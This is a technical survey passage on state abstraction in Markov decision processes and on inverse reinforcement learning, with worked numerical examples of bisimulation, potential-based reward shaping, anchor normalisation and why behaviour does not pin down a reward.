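At the start, all states in a group have the same value. If this holds for $V_n$, the sum over next states depends only on the total probability of moving to each group. For each action, these totals and the rewards are the same for every state in a group, so it holds for $V_{n+1}$ as well. Every step therefore gives the same values as value iteration in the merged MDP, and both converge to the same optimal values. An action that is best for a group is best in each of its states, so the agent can plan in the merged MDP, look up the group of its current state and take the action planned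 for that group.

### Relabelling actions

Bisimulation compares the same action in different states, so it misses some symmetries. Ravindran and Barto (2004), in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, give the example of a square grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, with the goal on the diagonal. Let A and B be mirror-image cells. Moving east from A and moving north from B both bring the agent one step closer to the goal, and the cells it reaches are also mirror images. But moving east from A is not equivalent to moving east from B, so A and B are not bisimilar, and bisimulation cannot shrink this grid at all.

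An MDP homomorphism can shrink it, because it maps actions as well as states. It sends each state $s$ to a state $f(s)$ of a smaller MDP, and each action $a$ available in $s$ to an action $g_s(a)$, such that

$$P'\bigl(f(s') \mid f(s), g_s(a)\bigr) = \sum_{t:\, f(t)=f(s')} P(t \mid s,a), \qquad R'\bigl(f(s), g_s(a)\bigr) = R(s,a).$$

Bisimulation is the special case in which $g_s$ leaves every action unchanged. In the grid, $f$ merges A with B, $g_A$ leaves east unchanged, and $g_B$ turns north into east. The agent plans in the smaller grid and translates each action back for the cell it is in, so "east" becomes "north" in B. If $g_s$ maps several actions to the same one, they are equally good, and Ravindran and Barto divide that action's probability equally among them, which makes the translated policy unique.

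A feature map on states cannot express this kind of merging. If an observer sees A and B as one state but records the actions as they were taken, "east" will sometimes lead towards the goal and sometimes not.

### Five kinds of state abstraction

Bisimulation preserves the rewards and the dynamics between groups for every action, including actions that a sensible agent would never take. A planner often needs less than this. To say how much less, let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, and let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return if the agent then acts optimally instead.

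In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman used these quantities to sort earlier methods into five kinds of state abstraction. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman, 2006) restates the results. Each kind allows at least as much merging as the one above it in the table. "Planning" here means solving the merged MDP. Q-learning uses no model. The agent keeps a table with an entry for each group and action, and after each step it moves the entry for the group it was in and the action it took towards the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the largest entry for the next group.

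| Abstraction | What merged states must share | Is the planned policy optimal? | Does Q-learning work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Rewards, and probabilities of moving to each group | Yes | Yes |
| $Q^\pi$-irrelevance | Action values under every policy that treats merged states alike | Yes | Yes |
| $Q^*$-irrelevance | Optimal action values | Yes | Yes |
| $a^*$-irrelevance | An optimal action and its value | Yes | The entries may never settle, but the best-looking actions are optimal if they do |
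| $\pi^*$-irrelevance | An optimal action | Not always | It can settle on a suboptimal policy |

Under the definition given above, model-irrelevance is the same as bisimulation. But *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* (2025) treats bisimulation as the coarser of the two, so readers need to check how each paper defines the terms.

A small grid world shows what each level discards. The state consists of the agent's X and Y coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action advances the colour, at a cost that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter at a fixed cost of 1. Walsh and colleagues find that $Q^*$-irrelevance ignores the counter but keeps the colour, because the colour affects the value of an action, even though that action is a bad one. They find that $a^*$-irrelevance keeps only X and Y, while $\pi^*$-irrelevance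 keeps only X, and planning with X alone gives a suboptimal policy.

Q-learning may not converge under $a^*$-irrelevance because merged states can have different values for suboptimal actions. The target for such an action then depends on which of the merged states the agent has been visiting, and this changes as the agent learns. If the agent follows a fixed policy, the Q-values converge.

Planning can fail even when merged states share an optimal action. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give an example with four states and two actions, solid and dashed. In either of the two starting states, solid gives a reward of 0 and leads to a rich state, while dashed gives 1 and leads to a poor state. The next action ends the episode. In the rich state, both actions give 3. In the poor state, solid gives 0 and dashed gives 1. Without discounting,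 solid followed by dashed is optimal, with a total reward of 3.

Dashed is an optimal action in both the rich state and the poor one, so $\pi^*$-irrelevance allows us to merge them. Both first actions then lead to the same group. If that group has value $v$, solid is worth $0 + v$ and dashed is worth $1 + v$, so the planner chooses dashed whatever $v$ is, and the agent ends up in the poor state with a total of 2. The two states share an optimal action, but choosing the right first action also depends on their optimal values, which are 3 and 1. Because these values differ, $a^*$-irrelevance would have kept the states apart.

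Jong and Stone get around the problem by ignoring a variable only inside an option, a routine that runs for several steps once the agent starts it. The agent still uses the full state to choose between options and ordinary actions, so it can learn to avoid an option that ignores too much. They also had to discover which variables are irrelevant, which is hard when several actions are equally good. In one run of Q-learning on their example, the two tied actions in the rich state had learned values of 3.00 and 2.60, which made the tie look like a real preference. They therefore applied a statistical test to 25 independent runs. In a simulated taxi task with 500 states, the test correctly showed that the passenger's destination doesn't matter while the taxi is on its way to the pick-up.

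### When merged states are only similar

Exact agreement is rare in practice, because transition probabilities usually come from estimates. Suppose state 2 in the four-state example leaves with probability 0.6 while state 1 leaves with probability 0.5, and we merge them anyway. The low group then has no single probability of leaving. Somebody who fits a merged model to data gets an average,

$$P'(H \mid G, a) = \sum_{s \in G} w(s)\, P(H \mid s, a),$$

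where $w(s)$ is the fraction of the visits to group $G$, among those in which the agent took action $a$, that were really visits to $s$. If every run starts in the loop of states 1 and 3, the estimate tends to 0.5. If every run starts in the other loop, it tends to 0.6. With many long runs, half of them in each loop, it tends to $17/31 \approx 0.548$. This is slightly less than the midpoint because the agent leaves state 2 sooner and so spends less of its time there.

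The merged probabilities therefore depend on both the environment and how the data were generated. The weights make no difference only when all the terms $P(H \mid s,a)$ are equal, as in a bisimulation. Ravindran and Barto define approximate homomorphisms with the same kind of average. In a learning agent, the weights depend on the agent's behaviour, so the merged model can change when the policy does, even if the environment stays the same. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997) avoids choosing weights by giving each merged probability as an interval, here from 0.5 to 0.6. However, the intervals also allow many unintended MDPs, which makes the resulting guarantees loose.

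#### Measuring how similar two states are

Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of bisimilarity with a distance. With rewards between 0 and 1, one version is

$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Bigl[ (1-\gamma)\,\bigl|R(s,a) - R(s',a)\bigr| + \gamma\, T_d\bigl(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a)\bigr) \Bigr].$$

$T_d$ is the Kantorovich distance between two probability distributions. If each distribution is a set of heaps of sand, one per state, then $T_d$ is the least total work needed to turn the first set into the second, where moving a unit of sand from $t$ to $t'$ takes $d(t,t')$ units of work. Since $d$ appears on both sides of the equation, one computes it by starting with a distance of 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. The distances grow towards a limit, and in the limit two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

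In the altered four-state example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance between states 1 and 2 is 0.106. If state 2's chance of leaving is 0.501 instead of 0.6, the distance is only 0.0011. So the distance shrinks smoothly to 0 as the two states become alike, while bisimulation keeps them apart until the probabilities are equal. The distance also limits how far apart the optimal values can be:

$$(1-\gamma)\,|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le d(s,s').$$

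For the chances 0.5 and 0.6 this allows a difference of up to 1.06, and the actual difference is 0.40.

*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) proves that the bisimulation distance equals the value of a robust MDP, in which an opponent chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set. We can think of this as a game on pairs of states, where one player chooses actions to expose differences in reward and the opponent pairs up the possible next states to hide them. Two states are bisimilar if the opponent can hide every difference.

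The same idea gives a distance between whole environments. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) defines the distance between two Markov chains as the lowest average discounted difference in their rewards when they run side by side. The minimum is taken over all ways of pairing their random moves that don't depend on future moves. Fixing a policy turns an environment into a Markov chain, so the distance can compare two policies in one environment, or two environments with a policy fixed in each.

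#### How much can an agent lose?

Suppose an agent plans in an approximately merged MDP and then acts in the original. Ravindran and Barto bound what it can lose compared with an optimal policy:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(K_r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta\,\frac{K_p}{2}\Bigr).$$

$K_r$ is the largest error in a reward, $K_p$ is the largest total error in the probabilities of moving from one state to the groups, and $\delta$ is the range of rewards in the merged MDP. If we merge states 1 and 2 of the example and set the chance of leaving to 0.55, then $K_r = 0$, $K_p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 9. No return in this MDP can be more than 10, so the bound rules out almost no loss. The actual loss is zero because there is only one action, and the merged values are off by only about 0.2. The bound has to hold for the worst MDP with errors of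 this size, and in most MDPs the loss is much smaller.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016) relaxes the exact abstractions by merging states that are similar rather than equal. In the relaxed version of $Q^*$-irrelevance, the optimal action values of merged states can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The merged MDP's action values are then off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and later errors are discounted. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value loses at most $2x/(1-\gamma)$ when the estimates are off by at most $x$. The total loss is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, whatever the weights in the merged model. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is $200\,\varepsilon$.

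*On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* (2025) gives the first regret bounds for policies from approximate bisimulation. The bounds depend on how one translates the policy for the merged states back to the original states. A more careful translation had a better guarantee and better results on randomly generated MDPs.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that finding the smallest MDP equivalent to a given one up to a set tolerance is NP-hard, although they can decide in polynomial time whether two MDPs are exactly equivalent. Approximate similarity is harder to work with because it isn't transitive. If three states have exit probabilities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 and the tolerance is 0.05, the middle state can be grouped with either of the others, but all three cannot form one group. A splitting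 algorithm therefore no longer has a single coarsest grouping to find.

#### Merging when the result is not an MDP

States with the same optimal action values need not have similar dynamics. With $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose state $x$ gives reward 0 and leads to a state with value 10, while state $y$ gives reward 9 and ends the episode. Both $x$ and $y$ have value 9. If we merge them, the observed process is in general not an MDP, but we can define an MDP by averaging their rewards and transition probabilities. If a fraction $w$ of the visits are to $x$, the merged state has value $w \times 0.9 \times 10 + (1-w) \times 9 = 9$ for every $w$. Planning with the averaged MDP therefore gives the right answer, even though it describes the process incorrectly.

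Hutter's *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) applies this to environments that are not MDPs, where the whole history replaces the state. It shows that solving a suitable small MDP approximately solves the original problem, as long as the groups are fine enough to represent the solution. It also gives an upper limit on the number of groups that holds for every environment.

The limit follows from a counting argument. With rewards between 0 and 1, each optimal action value is between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. If we divide this range into intervals of width $\varepsilon$ and merge two histories when their values fall into the same interval for every action, there are at most about $\bigl(1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\bigr)^{|A|}$ groups, however complicated the environment is. To keep the loss below 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound above requires $\varepsilon = 0.005$, which gives at most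 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million, groups for two actions. The number grows exponentially with the number of actions. The argument shows that a small MDP exists but not how to find it, because forming the groups requires the optimal values that the agent is trying to learn. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends Hutter's results to mappings that also relabel actions.

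### Learning the features

A robot with a camera may never see the same image twice, so it cannot list its states and split them into groups. Researchers instead train an encoder, a neural network that turns each observation into a short vector of numbers, and hope that observations with the same consequences get the same vector. For instance, leaves moving behind a road should not change a self-driving car's vector.

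A common method trains the encoder $\phi$ so that the distance between two encoded observations matches their bisimulation distance. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) gives the usual loss function, the average of $\bigl(\lVert \phi(s_i) - \phi(s_j) \rVert - d^\pi(s_i,s_j)\bigr)^2$ over pairs of states. The distance $d^\pi$ compares how two states behave under the current policy $\pi$ rather than under every action, which makes it much easier to estimate.

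However, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that the original distance is 0 for two observations that differ only in irrelevant noise, while $d^\pi$ can be positive, even if $\pi$ is optimal. For example, a policy may choose between two equally good actions according to the colour of the background. If those actions give rewards at different times, the background appears to matter. Estimates of $d^\pi$ also rely on an imperfect model of the transitions and on stored rewards from older policies.

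Luo and colleagues tested how well five of the methods and two baselines filter noise, using 370 combinations of simulated control tasks and kinds of noise. Besides the rewards, they measured the average distance between vectors for observations with the same relevant state but different noise, and compared it with the distance between randomly chosen observations. They also trained separate encoders on the distance loss alone, while another agent collected the data. These encoders filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next vector. Adding the distance loss to that prediction loss generally did not help.

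Much of the success of earlier methods seems to have come from other components, particularly this prediction loss and normalising the vectors. DeepMDP, a baseline that predicts rewards and next vectors but uses no distance, scored 168 out of 1,000 on one hard task without normalisation and 926 with it. The best distance-based method scored 917 with the same normalisation.

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, aim to learn the bisimulation itself, without using distances. Their method, VIBES, trains two networks to predict the encoder's next vector. One gets only the current vector and the action, and the other gets the entire history. If the second predicts better, the current vector must be missing information, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce the gap. The vector also has to predict the reward. Grouping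 histories with the same vector gives a bisimulation if the predictions of the next vector and the reward are both as good as the full history allows, and the data cover all histories and actions.

On six control tasks with videos playing in the background, shifting cameras and changing colours, VIBES averaged 701, compared with 599 for the best earlier method and 277 for DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing the images. In two robot-arm tasks, VIBES did about as well as DreamerV3 with less than a third as many parameters. Freed and colleagues also checked which images had similar vectors in these tasks. On the cube-lifting task, an image's nearest neighbours shared its background scene 8% of the time for VIBES and 41% for DreamerV3, compared with about 1% by chance, so VIBES ignores most but not all of the background. Without the second network, VIBES still averaged 606 on the six video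 tasks, which fits the finding of Luo and colleagues that simple prediction accounts for most of the performance.

The theorems behind VIBES do not rule out an encoder that memorises the whole history, since it also predicts perfectly, just as putting every state in its own group is always a bisimulation. A little noise added to each vector pushes VIBES to discard the background by limiting how much the vector can hold, but the theorems do not cover this effect. The same noise makes perfect prediction unattainable, so the method can only approach a bisimulation, and Freed and colleagues have no bound on the return that an agent loses as a result. They also note that the encoder discards whatever does not affect the reward it was trained on. If a new reward depends on those details, the encoder has to learn its features again.

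## Rewards that explain the same behaviour, 1994 to 2018

Grouping states by bisimulation requires knowing the rewards, but the reward is often unknown. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the reward is hard to write down even when a robot only has to insert a peg using camera images. Researchers may instead have records of what somebody did and try to infer the reward that person was pursuing.

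Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists and computer scientists took up this problem separately. Economists call their version dynamic discrete choice and mainly want to predict how people would respond to a change. One study estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under a very high tax on new cars to predict the effects of a lower tax that Denmark had hardly tried. Computer scientists call theirs inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and mainly want to train machines. The largest published application inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend better routes.

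Economists and computer scientists both found that behaviour does not determine the reward, even with unlimited data. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces the economists' result to John Rust in 1994 and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with making the same observation in 1998.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal?

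Andrew Ng and Russell introduced the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They began by describing every reward that makes a given policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write it as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$, and $P_\pi$ the matrix for the actions that policy $\pi$ chooses. The Bellman equation for $\pi$ is then

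$$V^\pi = R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R.$$

A policy is optimal exactly when no state offers a better action for the next step, after which the agent returns to the policy. This means that $R + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi \ge R + \gamma P_a V^\pi$ in every state and for every action $a$. The immediate reward $R$ cancels because it does not depend on the action. Substituting for $V^\pi$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

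$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

If $R = 0$, the left side is 0, so the zero reward satisfies the condition for every policy in every environment. Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many others. For example, suppose an environment has two states and two actions, stay and switch, and the agent always goes to state 2 and stays there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are $V(2) = 10R(2)$ and $V(1) = R(1) + 9R(2)$, and the condition reduces to $R(2) \ge R(1)$. Rewards of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2 satisfy it, and so do 0 and 0.001.

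Those two rewards differ only in their units, but in larger problems, rewards that explain the same behaviour can differ more seriously. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives the condition for one policy to be optimal in a small grid of white and shaded cells where the episode can end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, white cells must have a reward of at most 0, and the penalty for a shaded cell must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. If a white cell has a reward of −1, a shaded cell could therefore have a reward of −3 or −100. In another grid, where avoiding a shaded cell takes many more steps, an agent might cross the cell if its reward is −3 but go round it if its reward is −100.

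Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing one reward. Their main idea was to pick the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently. In the two-state example, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the widest margin comes from rewards of −1 and 1. The heuristic therefore selects the strongest preference the limits allow, although the behaviour doesn't show how strong the preference is.

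More data does not remove the need to choose among rewards that explain the same behaviour. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where the transition probabilities are estimated from samples. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, their method needs on the order of $n^2\log(nk)$ samples to find a reward that generates an optimal policy under the true transition probabilities. That reward may still differ from the agent's.

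### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward do not change optimal behaviour, whatever the transition probabilities are. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified them in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning.

Carelessly chosen extra rewards can change what the agent should do. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that they had rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simple version with four positions in a row before the goal. Each move has a reward of −1, except the final move to the goal, which has a reward of 100. Adding a bonus of 3 to each forward move except the final one makes a step forward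 worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. Going back and forth earns 1 per round trip, so without discounting an agent can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal.

The solution is to give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In Klassen's example the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A step forward still gains 3, but a step back now loses 3, so these cancel and the total reward for a round trip is −2, as it was originally.

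Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short proof that potential shaping is safe. Along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the added rewards sum to

$$\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr) + \gamma\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr) + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, and discounting makes the last remaining term vanish if the potentials are bounded. Every policy's value in state $s$ therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds for all of them. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point to closely related work by Evan Porteus in 1975.

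Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If adding a term $F(s,a,s')$ to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every original reward and every transition function, then $F$ must be potential shaping. To see why, take an original reward of zero, under which every policy is optimal. Every policy must stay optimal after $F$ is added, so all the routes an agent could choose from a state $s$ must have the same discounted total of $F$, which we call $-\Phi(s)$. This total equals the first term plus the discounted total from the next state, so $-\Phi(s) = F(s,a,s') - \gamma\Phi(s')$, which rearranges to the shaping formula.

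The requirement covers every transition function, including ones that let the agent jump between distant states. Jenner and colleagues prove that knowing the environment is a grid, but not where its walls are, does not make other changes safe. Their proof assumes that whenever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

The converse covers only additions to the reward, and multiplying a reward by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies. In a single known environment, other changes can keep an observed policy optimal too. In the grid of white and shaded cells, for example, raising the penalty for a shaded cell from 3 to 100 does so, although this change is not potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues later characterised the full ambiguity for an optimal policy in a single environment. If rewards may depend only on the current state, $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cannot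 vary with the next state, so $\Phi$ must be constant and shaping only adds a constant to the reward.

Potential shaping can also change how far ahead an agent needs to look. If $\Phi(s)$ is the optimal value of $s$, the best action in each state has an average shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. An agent that cares only about its next reward would therefore act optimally. Wiewiora (2011) proves that a learner that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra rewards but has $\Phi(s)$ added to its initial estimates of the action values.

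### How economists choose a normalisation

Rust's original application, published in 1987, was the replacement of bus engines. In each period a manager either keeps an engine or replaces it. The economist sees the state of the engine and the decision, but not the other considerations that vary from day to day. Dynamic discrete choice models treat these as random shocks to the reward of each action. If the shocks have a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, the observed choices follow the softmax rule,

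$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, apart from the current shock. Kang shows that an entropy-regularised agent, which has no shocks but receives a bonus for choosing at random, follows the same rule. Records of states and actions cannot distinguish the two.

Potential shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every action in state $s$. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of each choice probability by the same number, so the probabilities don't change. Magnac and Thesmar proved that this is essentially the only ambiguity left in the reward when the behaviour, the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known.

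Economists usually solve this by picking one action in each state, the anchor action, and fixing its reward in advance. Suppose engines are either new or worn, a new engine becomes worn after one period, and replacing an engine gives a new one in the next period. The manager replaces 10% of new engines and 50% of worn ones. We use replacement as the anchor action and set its reward to 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, we can find the other rewards in three steps.

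1. Let $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, the value of the state before the shocks are known. The softmax rule gives $V(s) = Q(s,\text{replace}) - \log \pi(\text{replace} \mid s)$. Since a replacement has reward 0 and leads to a new engine, $V(\text{new}) = 0.9\,V(\text{new}) - \log 0.1$, so $V(\text{new}) = 23.03$. Similarly, $V(\text{worn}) = 0.9 \times 23.03 - \log 0.5 = 21.42$.
2. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between their action values. For a new engine, keeping is worth $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ more than replacing. For a worn one, the two are equal.
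3. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's value leaves its reward. Keeping a new engine has a reward of 3.65, and keeping a worn one has a reward of 1.45.

Now suppose that replacing a worn engine really costs 2 more than replacing a new one. The same calculation with this anchor gives a different reward:

| Anchor | Replace new | Keep new | Replace worn | Keep worn |
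|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement always pays 0 | 0 | 3.65 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Replacing a worn engine costs 2 | 0 | 5.45 | −2 | 1.25 |

The rows differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 0 for new engines and 2 for worn ones. Both predict replacement rates of exactly 10% and 50%.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it does not limit the behaviour that the model can represent. But the anchor can affect predictions about what happens when the transitions change. If better engines stay new for another period half the time, the manager is predicted to replace 64% of worn engines under the first reward and 78% under the second. The predictions differ because the shaping term in the second row was based on the old transitions and no longer cancels. An economist forecasting the effect of better engines therefore needs evidence about the anchor's true reward,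 such as the price of a replacement.

### Rewards made of features

A large environment has too many states for a separate reward in each. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot x(s)$. For driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

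$$E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, w \cdot x(s_t)\Bigr] = w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t x(s_t)\Bigr].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature. If two policies have the same feature expectations, they have the same value for every choice of weights. A learner can therefore do as well as an expert by matching the expert's feature expectations, without learning the expert's weights.

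Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the earlier policies and repeats until the margin is small. The learner can then nearly match the expert's feature expectations with some mixture of these policies, picking one at random at the start of each run. The number of demonstrations required depends on the number of features, not the number of states. With two features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, about 1,750 demonstrations are enough to come within 1 of the expert's value with 95% probability. Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm may not recover the expert's reward.

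#### A missing feature

A learner can match a careful expert's feature expectations and still break a vase that the expert would avoid. Suppose two routes each reach a goal in two steps. One passes safely through a hallway, and the other knocks over a vase at the first step. The only feature is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the agent stays at the goal once it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both routes have the feature expectation $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \cdots = 8.1$. If the true reward is 1 at the goal and −5 for breaking the vase, the safe route is worth 8.1 and the other is worth $8.1 - 0.9 \times 5 = 3.6$.

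Two policies can have equal feature expectations but different values if the reward $R$ is not a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the average discounted number of visits to state $s$. The value of a policy is $\sum_s d_\pi(s)R(s)$, and its feature expectations are $\sum_s d_\pi(s)x(s)$. If $R$ is not of this form, some shift of visits between states changes the total reward but leaves the total number of visits and every feature total the same. In an environment where the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, there are two policies that differ by a small shift of this kind. Matching feature expectations therefore guarantees equal value in every environment only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which adds the same amount to every policy's value.

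Abbeel and Ng bound the learner's loss when the reward is only approximately linear in the features. The bound is proportional to the largest amount of reward the features miss in any state, so it is small if they miss little everywhere, but large if they leave out a vase that matters a lot.

Adding a feature for the broken vase solves the matching problem. The feature expectations are then (8.1, 0) for the safe route and (8.1, 0.9) for the route that breaks the vase, so a learner that matches the careful expert's feature expectations has to avoid the vase. The expert's behaviour still doesn't show how much the vase is worth, since a penalty of 0.01 would also make the safe route optimal.

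#### The maximum-entropy choice

Many policies can match the same feature expectations, and many weights can make the same policy optimal. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's feature expectations and is otherwise as random as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

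$$p(\tau) \propto e^{\,w \cdot x(\tau)},$$

where $x(\tau)$ is the total of the features along trajectory $\tau$ and the weights $w$ make the averages match. Trajectories with equal feature totals are equally likely, and a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. The model therefore allows for an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, provided that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, this approach has mostly replaced the widest-margin methods.

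Maximum entropy gives a unique distribution, but it does not make up for a missing feature. If the features omit the vase, the two routes have the same feature totals, so the model gives each a probability of one half. A learner that follows this distribution breaks the vase half the time, for an average value of 5.85, even if the expert never broke one.

### Choosing new environments

An observer can watch the same agent in several environments instead of choosing among the rewards that fit one. Amin and Singh use Ng and Russell's condition to track which rewards each observation rules out. The condition is a set of linear inequalities, so the rewards that fit one environment form a region with flat sides. The rewards that fit several environments lie where their regions overlap, and adding a well-chosen environment makes this overlap much smaller.

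For example, suppose an agent's best state is worth 1, its worst is worth 0 and a third is worth an unknown amount $v$ in between. We build an environment where one action leads permanently to the third state, while the other leads permanently to either the best state, with probability 0.5, or the worst. If the agent chooses the third state, $v$ is at least 0.5. We then repeat the test with the probability raised to 0.75 if the agent chose the third state, or lowered to 0.25 if it didn't. Each environment halves the range, so ten of them determine $v$ to within about 0.001. When the observer can choose the transitions freely, Amin and Singh need only a logarithmic number of environments.

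Real experimenters seldom have this freedom. A psychologist can rearrange a maze but can't send a mouse to a random place with probability 0.75. Amin and Singh show that when the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, a greedy method that always tries the most informative one next is close to the best possible.

The zero reward is consistent with the behaviour observed in every experiment. Amin and Singh therefore define success as finding the reward, up to units, unless the true reward is constant. No algorithm could also be guaranteed to recognise a constant reward, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may act exactly like one with real preferences, and an algorithm that always recognised the first would misjudge the second.

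New environments can also reveal a missing feature. Suppose we lengthen the safe route by a step, so that the route past the vase is now faster, and the agent still takes the safe route. A positive reward for reaching the goal can't explain that choice. If the reward depends only on the goal feature, it must be zero to fit the behaviour, which suggests that the agent cares about something the features omit.

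### Separating the reward from the planning

That conclusion assumes that the agent behaves optimally, but it might have misjudged which route was faster. Armstrong and Mindermann treat how an agent plans as a second unknown. They define a planner as any function that takes a reward and produces a policy, and ask which pairs of planner and reward could have produced the observed policy.

Without further assumptions, every reward could have. For any reward, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed policy. Take a person who walks around the vase. Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis allows all of these explanations:

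| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best policy | Dislikes breaking the vase |
| Chooses the worst policy | Likes breaking the vase |
| Produces this behaviour whatever the reward | Zero |
| Maximises only the next reward | 1 for each action the person actually takes, 0 for any other |

Watching the person in more environments may not help identify their reward, because someone who plans perfectly for a reward $R$ behaves the same in every environment as someone who plans as badly as possible for $-R$.

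The difference matters to a machine that tries to help. Whatever policy the machine follows, its losses under $R$ and $-R$ add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under $R$. Its loss under one of the two rewards is therefore at least half this gap. If the machine had to choose between the two routes for a person who might love or hate breaking vases, the gap would be 4.5, so it could not guarantee a loss below 2.25. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, proved by Tom Everitt and colleagues in 2017.

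#### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations cannot separate a reward from its opposite. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for any planner and reward that together fit the behaviour, a few extra instructions can apply the planner to the reward to obtain the policy, and a few more can turn the policy into either of the last two explanations in the table. Those two are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation. A short addition can also reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back, so a planner that deliberately does its worst need not be much more complicated than one that does its best.

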